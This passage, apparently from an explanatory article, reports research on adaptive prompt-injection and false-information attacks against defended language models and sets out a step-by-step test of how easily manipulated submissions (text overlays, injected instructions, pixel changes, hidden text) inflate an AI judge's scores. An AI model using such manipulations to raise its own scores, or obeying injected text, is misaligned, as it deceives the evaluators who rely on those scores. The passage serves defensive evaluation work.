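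*PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) then tested a stronger adaptive attacker on Meta-SecAlign-8B. This model appears to be the one PIArena calls SecAlign++, because both papers report the same success rates for the earlier attacks. The new attacker succeeded 87% of the time with one attempt and in almost every case with ten. In a test with software agents, the fixed attacks never succeeded against GPT-5-nano, while the adaptive attacker succeeded 95% of the time with one attempt.

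Yin and colleagues conclude that none of the defences they tested both resisted the adaptive attacker and preserved normal performance. The same research group produced both papers, and neither tested a judge. Their attackers could also query the defended system and observe its replies, which is possible for a developer with a copy of a public benchmark's judge but not for an author who gets one confidential review.

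One PIArena experiment is especially relevant to false captions. The attacker inserted false information into the documents a model used to answer questions, so the text didn't need to contain an instruction. The attack succeeded 81% of the time without a defence and 44% to 82% of the time with seven of the eight defences. The eighth, AttentionTracker, again had a low rate, but the model couldn't do its normal task at all on that dataset when using it. Geng and colleagues point out that the defences have no way to verify the information. A judge can at least compare a caption with the picture, so a defence for images should test whether it does.

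### A test for a deployed judge

An operator can combine these lessons in a test of the complete system, including its prompt, its software and any screening:

1. Collect real submissions of varying quality, with scores from human raters, and include many poor ones that have room to gain.
2. Make a manipulated version of each submission without improving the work itself. Cover text overlays, injected instructions, pixel changes and, for documents, hidden text.
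3. Have the judge score both versions several times under the same conditions. In comparisons, use both orders.
4. Use some of the manipulations to choose the defence and keep others for the final test. The held-out set should include whole types of manipulation, not just new wordings of familiar ones.
5. Give a separate team access to the defended judge and let it adapt its attacks. The number of attempts should match what a real evaluated party could make.
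6. Ask people to review large score changes without telling them which version is manipulated.

The main result is the average score inflation. If $\bar{J}$ is the mean score over repeated runs, $v_i$ the clean version of submission $i$ and $v_i'$ the manipulated one, then

$$\hat{I} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\bar{J}(v_i') - \bar{J}(v_i)\big)$$

The operator should also compare two sets of runs on the clean submissions to see how often scores rise by chance. The operator should report accuracy on clean submissions too, because a judge that gives everything the same score is impossible to steer but useless.

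The number of submissions determines how small an effect the test can detect. Maloyan uses a standard bound for estimating a rate to within $\epsilon$ at 95% confidence:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 40}{2\epsilon^2}$$

An estimate accurate to within ten percentage points requires 185 submissions, and one accurate to within five points requires 738. These have to be different submissions, because scoring the same one ten times doesn't provide ten independent examples.

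Human review should continue after deployment. Reviewers can find submissions that need attention by looking for disagreement among a committee's judges or large differences between the scores of altered copies of the same submission. They should also check a random sample of the rest, since a caption that raises every judge's score by the same amount causes no disagreement.
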